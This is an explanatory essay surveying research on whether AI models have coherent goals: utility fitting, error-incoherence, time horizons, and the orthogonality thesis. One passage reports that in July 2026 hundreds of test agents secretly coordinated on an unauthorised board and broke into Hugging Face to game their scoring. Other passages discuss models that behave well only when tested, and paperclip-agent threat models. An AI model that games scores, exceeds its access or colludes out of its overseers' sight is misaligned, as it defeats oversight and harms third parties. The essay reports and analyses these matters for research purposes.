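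Some results concern goals more directly. The researchers tested whether models value a situation for what it is likely to lead to. If a good ending has a utility of 1 and a bad ending 0, a situation with a 70% chance of the good ending should have a utility of 0.7. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so the test did not guarantee a good fit. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

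The most widely troubling results were the "exchange rates" between lives. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly 10 American lives, and one atheist's life as much as roughly 10 Christians' lives. These figures come from a curve fitted to the utilities of different numbers of lives:

U(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

If *a* is 1 for both countries, and *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States, one Japanese life has the same utility as 10 American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. If *a* is 0.1 instead, a gap of only 0.23 in *b* produces the same exchange rate. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a small national bias if the model assigns nearly the same utility to one life as to ten.

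GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when the researchers changed the language, the wording or the labels of the options, or asked the question after a long software task. However, a model with a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, would still have to answer "A" or "B", so more decisive answers may not be the sign of more complete preferences that Mazeika and colleagues took them for. Combining the answers from both orders can also mislead, because a model that always answered "A" would appear to be indifferent between all the options.

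### When a better option does worse

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy, and that coherent values should also carry over to new cases. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and used an AI model to help write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. One set might run from slightly looser restrictions on worship to complete religious freedom. They then had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as any worse one.

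On average, the 16 model configurations passed only 59.5% of these comparisons. When two versions of the same outcome appeared side by side, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but improving an outcome did not reliably make them more likely to choose it over a different one. Larger models were not consistently better. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 mini passed 74.3% of the comparisons and the larger GPT-5.4 only 58.6%. Reasoning raised the pass rate of five of the six models tested with and without it, although it had not reduced bias in Kraishan's scenarios.

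The pass rate is an imperfect measure of coherence. A single changed answer out of 20 could make a model fail a comparison, while a model that ignored the improvements would always pass, because its rate of choosing the outcome would never fall. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6, when run with reasoning, had the highest pass rate (80.1%) but showed a reliable upward trend in only 58.0% of comparisons, the lowest share of any configuration.

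### One ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that language models can have circular preferences because they learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, just as a board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences when its members disagree. The researchers asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did.

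These extra rankings do not always represent different values. American cities have only one correct order by population, yet explaining the answers of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, took the equivalent of almost five rankings, presumably because the model was confused about the cities.

The statistical test that Chawla and colleagues use against single rankings also does not rule out Mazeika's formula. The test assumes that if a model chooses A over B 63% of the time and B over C 84% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 84% of the time. This is true if all utilities have the same variance. But if A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and A has a variance of 8 while the others have 0.5, Mazeika's formula gives 63% for A over B and 84% for B over C, but only 75% for A over C. A cycle like the one about the athlete is a more serious problem, because no single scale can produce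 it.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models consistently treat some moral wrongs as worse than others. The models read pairs of short stories, each about a violation of a different principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and chose the worse violation. Each model made 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders, giving 60 sets in all. A single ranking fitted 60% of the sets. The models followed their ranking decisively, with a probability of at least 90% on every pair, in only 13% of the sets. GPT-5.2 did so most often, in six of its 12 sets.

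Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 87% of cases. But when the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to share almost the same moral hierarchy, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of them, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can mislead if, for example, a model judges lying worse than stealing 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other. The 60% average looks like a mild preference but describes neither result.

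Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders, so some of the consistency they found could have the same cause. However, Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off, and models might give more stable answers with it on. Wasson and colleagues also found that a mixture of consistent rankings fitted only 22% of the sets, so Chawla's explanation does not seem to apply to most of these moral choices.

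A ranking also leaves out how strongly one option is preferred to another, which a utility function should measure. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a given person would pay for various items. If the person would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, swapping the second for the first should be worth £10. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function. But the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the inconsistency may show poor judgement about people rather than unstable goals.

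### Risk, ambiguity and mood

Transitivity is only one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms that a model's preferences must satisfy for it to be represented as an expected utility maximiser. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on all four. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, while those that didn't often violated them.

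The researchers then studied the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B in more detail. When the probabilities were known, it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. It also gave stated probabilities roughly the right weight and showed little sign of loss aversion.

The model behaved differently when a probability was unknown. It strongly favoured a bet with a 50% chance of winning over a similar bet with unknown odds. This preference, called ambiguity aversion, can conflict with expected utility theory. Suppose a jar contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone who prefers a known 50% chance to a bet on red must think red is less than 50% likely. If they also prefer the known chance to a bet on black, they must think black is less than 50% likely too, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. A single choice of the known odds doesn't prove a conflict, because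 someone who thinks red is exactly 50% likely would be indifferent and could choose either bet.

Emotion changed the model's choices considerably. A prompt describing even mild fear made it refuse every gamble, and one describing anger made it accept gambles worth less than the certain amount. These prompts partly test obedience, since the model could treat the emotion as an instruction about how to behave, so Tak and colleagues also induced emotions by altering the model's internal activity. The effects were smaller and less reliable, but fear still made the model more cautious. A utility function fitted to the model's usual choices would therefore not describe its choices when a conversation puts it in a different role.

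Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that twelve models all disliked risk when choosing investments. They estimated the value that a model gives to an investment as:

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in percent, σ is its standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 30%. With Qwen 3 8B's β of 0.003, the investments are worth about 4.6 and 5.1, so the model should choose the riskier one. With Ministral 3 8B's β of 0.011, they are worth about 3.6 and −2.6, so that model should choose the safer one.

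This does not necessarily contradict Tak's finding that Qwen3-4B was risk-neutral. Buchanan and Foster required the models to answer immediately, without reasoning, and two other Qwen models were among the least risk-averse they tested.

Every model consistently preferred an investment that was better in both return and risk. Their preferences rarely formed cycles, with transitivity scores between 0.857 and 1.000. But adding a third, clearly worse investment often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This matters most when a model likes the two almost equally, because a small shift can then reverse its choice. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices matched the target closely. Developers may be able to replace a model's default preferences, at least in choices of this kind.

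### Ranking an outcome without working for it

A model can rank one outcome above another without having the goal of bringing it about. The ranking might be an opinion, or an answer that suits the role of a helpful assistant. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would do better work to bring about outcomes they rank highly.

The researchers tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model first chose between four kinds of outcomes: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. According to the forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the models mostly had sensible preferences, such as saving more lives rather than fewer, but some of the disturbing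 preferences reappeared. For instance, the models ranked atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and they translated texts from Chinese into English. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote two versions, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. In each of 8,400 comparisons, three AI judges chose between the two versions by majority vote. They were not told which outcome each version was written for.

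The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, leaving out ties, and the 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6% includes the 50% expected by chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The researchers used the same tasks and judging process to test other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Win rate of the changed version | 95% interval |
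|---|---|---|
| Urging the model to do its best | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Promising to fund a harmful cause instead of naming no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The judges could evidently detect better writing, and the models could produce it. Urging the models to do well made their incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

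Zhou and Ackerman also tested several other explanations. The outcomes did not seem too similar to matter, since larger gaps in utility did not produce higher win rates, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives brought no improvement. The encouraging prompt had easily beaten the ordinary one, which suggests that the models had room to improve, but the preferred outcomes did not beat the ordinary prompt. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. These results are good evidence that the rankings did not motivate the models on these tasks, although Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models available.

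### Where else could a preference show?

Goals could affect more than the quality of a model's writing. A surgeon may care much more about some patients than others and still operate on all of them with equal care. Similarly, developers train models to do every task well, so a model might have real preferences that don't affect the quality of its work. This explanation is not entirely satisfying, because the models clearly could have written better, and an agent that badly wanted to save 1,000 people should have done so.

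But a model might not believe that lives depend on its essay. In the discussion of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, one reader acknowledged that a writing task with lives at stake is hard to make realistic. The reply was that a more explicit prompt could reveal what the researchers hoped to see, and that other researchers can try different tasks.

A ranking would be much better evidence of a goal if it also helped explain what the model did in other situations. Someone who wants to protect the rainforest might donate money, avoid certain products and vote for a particular party, and that desire would help explain all three actions. Mazeika's question about the museum fire tests this only slightly, since naming a painting is still stating a preference.

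*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, by Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), looked at other kinds of behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences might therefore influence which tasks a model accepts but not how well it does them.

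*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used games as another test. It used models' answers to direct questions to predict the results of the final round of various games, when there were no later moves to plan for. The predictions were often wrong, most consistently about how much money the model itself won. The answers were therefore a misleading guide to how much the models would pursue their own gain.

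Researchers can also infer preferences from decisions under uncertainty. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for both its probabilities and its decision, then estimate how much weight it gives each possible mistake. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of having a disease and recommends treatment. If it is minimising expected harm, it must give a missed case at least four times the weight of an unnecessary treatment, because at four times the expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Making the same trade-off with other patients and diseases would be evidence of a stable aim.

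Zhou and Ackerman did find one sign that outcomes can affect how well a model works. The models wrote worse when winning would fund a harmful cause, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. The researchers had chosen causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so the effect may come from safety training. It would still be just as relevant to predicting behaviour, because an aversion can affect what a model does wherever it came from.

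## Do AI systems act more consistently as they grow more capable?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more consistently between outcomes, but the models they tested only had to name an option. Acting consistently means working towards the same goal over many steps and on many occasions. More capable AI systems can complete much longer tasks than earlier ones. But when they fail at hard questions, they often fail differently each time. There is also little evidence on whether a system pursues the same goal from one task to the next.

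### The "hot mess" conjecture

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that a very intelligent machine would pursue a single goal relentlessly. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher then at Google, conjectured instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the "hot mess theory of intelligence", since people seem to be the most intelligent animals yet change their aims and undermine their own plans. He also argued that acting only to maximise one utility function is a very demanding constraint, and is harder for a complex system to satisfy. Similarly, Bales argues that people's detailed preferences can conflict in more ways than those of simpler animals.

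To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, famous people and organisations. Five then ranked them by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody ranked both or knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, the more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent. However, the participants agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment.

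The survey's question about coherence may explain the disagreement. It covered how well an entity's behaviour fitted a single fixed utility function, how well it fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A thermostat does well on all three because it does only one thing. Someone who wants a career, a family and a garden is harder to describe, but need not be undermining any of those aims. Someone who makes the same resolution every January and drops it every February is undermining their own aim. The survey's answers can't be used to separate complicated goals from self-defeating behaviour, and only the latter is a failure of rationality.

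The choice of organisations could also have distorted the result. An organisation might become well known because it has brilliant staff or because it is unusually well coordinated. A list of famous organisations would then include few that lack both, so intelligence and coherence could be negatively related on the list even if they are unrelated among organisations in general. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub judged the arguments reasonable but too weak to give the conclusions much support.

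Even if the conjecture is right, less coherent agents could be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. Suppose a person has a capability of 1 and applies 80% of it coherently, while a machine has a capability of 10 and applies 30% coherently. The person's effectiveness is then 0.8 and the machine's is 3.

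### Repeated mistakes and scattered mistakes

Sohl-Dickstein later worked with other researchers on a measure that doesn't depend on opinions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and split their errors into bias² and variance, which correspond to bias² and noise² in the equation that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use for human judgements. Variance measures how much a model's answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

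error-incoherence = variance / error, with each added up over all questions

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions many times, and both are wrong half the time. The first model always gets the same 50 questions right, and on each of the others it gives the same wrong answer every time. The second gets every question right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random.

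The error calculation represents each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the rest. A wrong answer differs from the correct one in two places, so its squared error is 2. Both models are wrong half the time, so both have an average error of 1.

The scattering model's average answer to each question is 1/2 for the right option and 1/6 for each wrong one. Its squared bias is therefore (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)², or 1/3, and the remaining 2/3 of its error is variance. The repeater's answers never vary, so all of its error is bias.

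| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scatterer | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

Asking the scattering model each question many times and taking its most common answer would almost always give the right one, but doing the same with the repeater would not improve its answers.

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of this calculation based on logarithms, but squared errors gave similar results.

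### Longer reasoning, more scattered mistakes

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In most experiments, each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

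On all these tasks, the models' errors were more scattered on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently on almost every attempt. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence on the science questions rose with reasoning length at nearly the same rate in small and large models, even though the larger ones got more answers right.

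Harder questions probably cause both longer reasoning and more scattered answers. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. The same pattern held for the number of actions in the software tasks.

The effect of model size depended on the experiment. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less scattered. On the hardest questions, errors were equally or more scattered as size increased, though the trend was noisy.

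In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

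Averaging several answers reduced the scatter, as expected from theory. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to a tenth and leaves the bias unchanged. For the scattering model in the example, variance would fall from 2/3 to 1/15, and error-incoherence from 2/3 to 1/6. Averaging is much less useful for an agent acting in the world, because it cannot average actions such as deleting a customer's files and keeping them.

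Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

### Is error-incoherence really incoherence?

Critics objected that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. For example, a broken model that answers "B" to every question has an error-incoherence of zero, while a highly accurate model that makes one random mistake in a million answers scores close to 1. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure "incoherence", but the researchers have since renamed it "error-incoherence" to clarify that it describes only the makeup of a model's errors.

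A model can therefore become more consistent while its error-incoherence rises. For example, if a larger model reduces squared bias from 8 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, its answers vary half as much, but variance rises from 1/3 to 2/3 of its error.

Some variation is also harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analysed 1,140 attempts by six models at 19 tasks that required software tools. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details of their requests. Agents that used the same sequence of tools each time succeeded more often, while variation in the details made no significant difference. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), however, disagreement between attempts predicted failure better than the agents' stated confidence did.

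Comparing long and short attempts at the same question does not fully control for difficulty either. A science question might seem to have only one plausible answer at first glance, while a longer argument could lead to any of three. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering.

Deliberately changing the length of reasoning is a better test of whether it causes scattered errors. When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget helps models detect and correct mistakes. Long reasoning therefore seems to be mainly a sign that a model is having trouble, not the cause of its scattered errors.

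The critics also accused the paper of overstating the effect of size, since in most experiments larger models were as error-incoherent as smaller ones or less so. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three main settings showed a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two were the 2023 opinion survey and the small experiment with the mathematical surface. The language models gave mixed results, which better support the more cautious claim in his reply that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less scattered.

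Sohl-Dickstein agreed that AI companies are working hard to make systems that achieve difficult goals, but he argued that they are trying to reduce the total error and put no real pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. He trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to how very capable systems will fail, because such trends have often held from small models to large ones. He added that a machine secretly pursuing the wrong goal would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. This is true only if researchers observe the outcome, because a machine that behaved well whenever it was being tested would show little bias.

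### Staying on task for longer

METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, measures something closer to sustained effort. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure. They estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes and that the figure for leading models was doubling about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would mean eightfold growth each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

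An agent that often gets distracted will rarely finish a long task. If a task has 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent needs to get each step right 99.3% of the time to have an even chance of finishing. With 1,000 steps, it needs 99.93%. An agent that can notice and repair its mistakes can succeed with lower accuracy, but to repair them it has to keep track of what it was trying to do.

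The exact figures are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

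Progress is also slower where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, however long that is, and its failures could be completely different from one another. The time horizon also measures how well a model pursues a goal someone has given it, so a long time horizon shows that the model can stick to a goal, but not that it has goals of its own.

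### Hundreds of agents with a shared purpose

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents worked for days towards a goal their developer had not approved. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and had meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

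Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The investigators concluded that agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, more than to steal answers. Agents recognised that the intrusion was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help one another.

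The agents were well organised. One assigned work to hundreds of others, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also duplicated work and came into conflict, but random errors could not explain how hundreds of them came to work on the same project.

In Hägele and colleagues' terms, this failure looks much more like bias than variance, because many agents departed from OpenAI's intentions in the same direction. It does not refute their findings, because they believed that their own tasks rewarded the intended behaviour and warned that bias could come to dominate when training rewards the wrong thing. An agent trained to earn high scores might well look for another way to earn them when honest work cannot succeed.

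The incident is still weak evidence of a lasting goal within each agent. The agents had similar instructions, faced similar obstacles and read one another's messages, all of which would push them towards the same plan. The investigators also relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reveal why the agents acted as they did.

### The same goal in different tasks

Error-incoherence compares repeated attempts at one task, time horizons measure success at assigned tasks, and the July incident was a single episode. Researchers would need to follow the same systems through many different tasks to find out whether greater capability makes them pursue one goal consistently.

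Some studies have begun to compare behaviour across tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports that four models ranked in the same order for consistency in question answering and in software repair. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that behave consistently when they repeat a task from agents that also behave consistently across different tasks. The leading systems were about equally consistent on easy, medium and hard tasks, and most of them shared a decisive style of working. But two agents can share a style and have opposite goals.

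A more direct test would be to give a system unrelated tasks with different instructions and examine what it does when it departs from those instructions. If it did so to get a higher score in programming, essay writing and customer service, a goal of scoring highly would explain all three. If this pattern were stronger in more capable systems, that would be good evidence that greater capability makes goals more consistent.

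## Does being rational settle what an agent ultimately wants?

A machine could consistently pursue a terrible goal in everything it did. For example, an AI system could be as good as any person at science, planning and argument, but want only to maximize the number of paperclips. It would melt down a hospital's beds to make wire for them. An engineer might ask this system whether it ought to care about anything else, and it might use all its abilities to think the question through.

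If being rational only means choosing good means to one's ends, the machine can reflect on its goal and rationally keep pursuing it. Some philosophers defend richer kinds of rationality, by which its goal would be irrational. But they have not shown that a machine must be rational in any of these senses to be highly capable.

### Reason as the servant of desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason cannot determine our ends. We discover by reasoning how ideas are related, as in mathematics, or what causes what, but neither kind of discovery moves anyone who doesn't already want something. A merchant adds up accounts to find out how much it will take to pay a debt, and the total wouldn't matter to a merchant who didn't care about debts or money. Similarly, if the paperclip agent discovered that a new alloy would double its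 output, it would act on this because it wants paperclips. It might also discover that patients will die without their beds, but it will carry on if this discovery affects nothing it wants.

Hume also argued that reason deals with truth and falsity, and that a desire is neither true nor false. A belief can be false because it represents the world, whereas anger is just a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. On his view, a desire is unreasonable only if it depends on a false belief about what exists or which means will work. Someone who wants a fruit because it looks delicious will stop wanting it on learning that it tastes bad, and the paperclip agent will lose interest in an iron mine on learning that the mine is empty. If no such mistake is involved, Hume held, it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger.

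People seem to reason themselves out of goals. Hume explained this by arguing that some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. A banker who resigns after months of reflection to spend more time with the family probably cared about the family all along. The paperclip agent has no second desire to weigh against its goal when it reflects.

One might object that a desire can be mistaken, because wanting something involves seeing it as worth having, and paperclips may not be worth having. Hume would answer that only the agent's judgement is mistaken. The agent could stop believing that paperclips are worth having and still want them, much as a smoker can think cigarettes worthless and still want one.

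### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) applied a similar idea to machines in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The name refers to the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

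Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, and in that sense his orthogonality thesis is hard to deny. The same skill at finding plans can serve any goal, just as a program that finds the quickest route to a hospital can also find the quickest route to a casino. Bostrom avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to include more than instrumental rationality.

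The thesis fits Hume's view well, but Bostrom says it does not depend on it. Suppose Hume was wrong, and the belief that killing is wrong can motivate an agent without help from any desire. The paperclip agent could still exist in at least three ways:

- It has the belief and feels its pull, but its desire for paperclips is always stronger.
- It never forms the belief, because great skill at prediction and planning does not require it.
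- It has such an alien design that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, although it still finds and carries out plans that produce paperclips.

Someone who thinks that real moral knowledge overrides every desire will reject the first possibility, but would need separate arguments against the other two.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. According to the forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, people often confuse the two and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. The warning is fair, because even if almost any goal is possible, it doesn't follow that developers will pick one at random. The thesis only means that we can't rely on intelligence alone to give a machine good goals.

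### Could anyone build the paperclip agent?

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a slightly narrower thesis without taking sides on the nature of morality. It excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent. Armstrong argues that a highly intelligent agent could exist with almost any other goal.

Hutter's ideal agent AIXI works with any reward, so if the reward depended on the number of paperclips, AIXI would be the best possible paperclip maker. Computable versions of AIXI also work with any reward, but they only approximate the best possible agent.

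The next argument is that such an agent could physically exist. If a designer with AIXI's unlimited resources could build a machine that works in the real world and makes as many paperclips as possible, then that machine is possible, even though the designer is not. Anyone who denies that an efficient paperclip agent could exist must hold that this designer would fail, that no training or evolution could ever produce such an agent, and that a human society would fail to build one even with a million years and enormous resources. They must also hold that a society that badly wanted paperclips could not organise itself to make them. This is the hardest to believe, since countries at war have turned much of their economies over to making weapons.

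Armstrong acknowledges that these consequences all follow from the original denial, so they show how strong a claim it is but are not separate evidence against it. An opponent could also reply that a society would make paperclips only as a means to something else, perhaps because a powerful enemy had threatened it. Armstrong answers that one machine could contain both the part making the threat and the part being threatened. A simple part would count paperclips and punish the rest whenever there were too few. The rest might care only about avoiding punishment, but the machine as a whole would make paperclips from almost any starting point, which is what Armstrong means by having a goal. This notion of a goal is thin, but it is enough to predict what would happen to the hospital.

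Armstrong also has to show that people could build such agents. For human-level agents, he points to the range of goals that people already have, from those of saints to those of serial killers, and suggests that developers could copy these goals and extend them. Superhuman machines are a harder case, because their goals might all converge as they became more intelligent. But for that to happen, every designer who wanted paperclips would have to fail, despite doing everything they could to prevent it. Even if goals did change unexpectedly, they might just as easily diverge as converge.

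Armstrong's best argument here concerns an oracle, an AI that accurately predicts the consequences of any action. A human-level AI that wanted paperclips could describe a thousand plans to the oracle, ask how many paperclips each would produce, and carry out the best. Together, the two would act as a superintelligent paperclip agent. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must therefore think the oracle is impossible too. They could reply that a truly intelligent oracle would refuse to help, but this assumes that great predictive ability requires moral concern, which is the point in dispute, and weather models already predict storms without any moral concern.

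Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it. The argument also leaves open whether the paperclip goal is rational.

### Are some goals irrational in themselves?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any on future Tuesdays. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the pain on Tuesday will be his own and that when it comes he will mind it as much as anyone would. On Hume's view, his preference is not irrational. Parfit thought it plainly irrational, because the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad a pain is.

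If Parfit is right, a final goal can be irrational even when an agent has made no mistake about the facts or about how to achieve it. The paperclip agent looks like a similar case, because it knows exactly what the patients will suffer but gives their suffering no weight compared with a paperclip. If the day of the week is not a reason to ignore suffering, the shape of a piece of wire doesn't seem to be one either.

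There is another explanation of what is wrong with the man. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the case, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will try to cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the appointment. Her fault may therefore be structural, because her plans at different times conflict, rather than a fault in what she wants. Street also imagined a being whose psychology changes every week, so that it feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it. Its plans don't conflict, and Petersen accepts that it could be indifferent to future Tuesdays and still be coherent.

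The paperclip agent wants the same thing every day, so it has no conflict like Hortense's. The Tuesday case therefore counts against it only if Parfit was right that the man's preference is itself irrational. Even then, as Bostrom replies, the man could be brilliant at planning, and so could the paperclip agent.

### Does agency commit one to morality?

Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant have tried to show that any agent is already committed to morality, whatever it wants. Christine Korsgaard's version, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), begins with an agent's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. To answer, the agent relies on some idea of itself that it values, such as being a parent or a maker of paperclips. It can step back from that idea too, but it cannot stop being an agent that needs reasons to act. Korsgaard argues that if it treats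 anything as a reason, it must value itself as a reflective agent. She adds that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so it must also value other reflective agents. On this account, by melting down the beds, the paperclip agent would violate a value it relies on whenever it acts.

Alan Gewirth reached a similar conclusion in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He argued that an agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve anything, so it must claim a right to them. Because it bases this claim only on being an agent with purposes, it must accept that every other agent has the same right. According to Armstrong, at least one researcher has proposed this argument as a starting point for work on the morality of AI.

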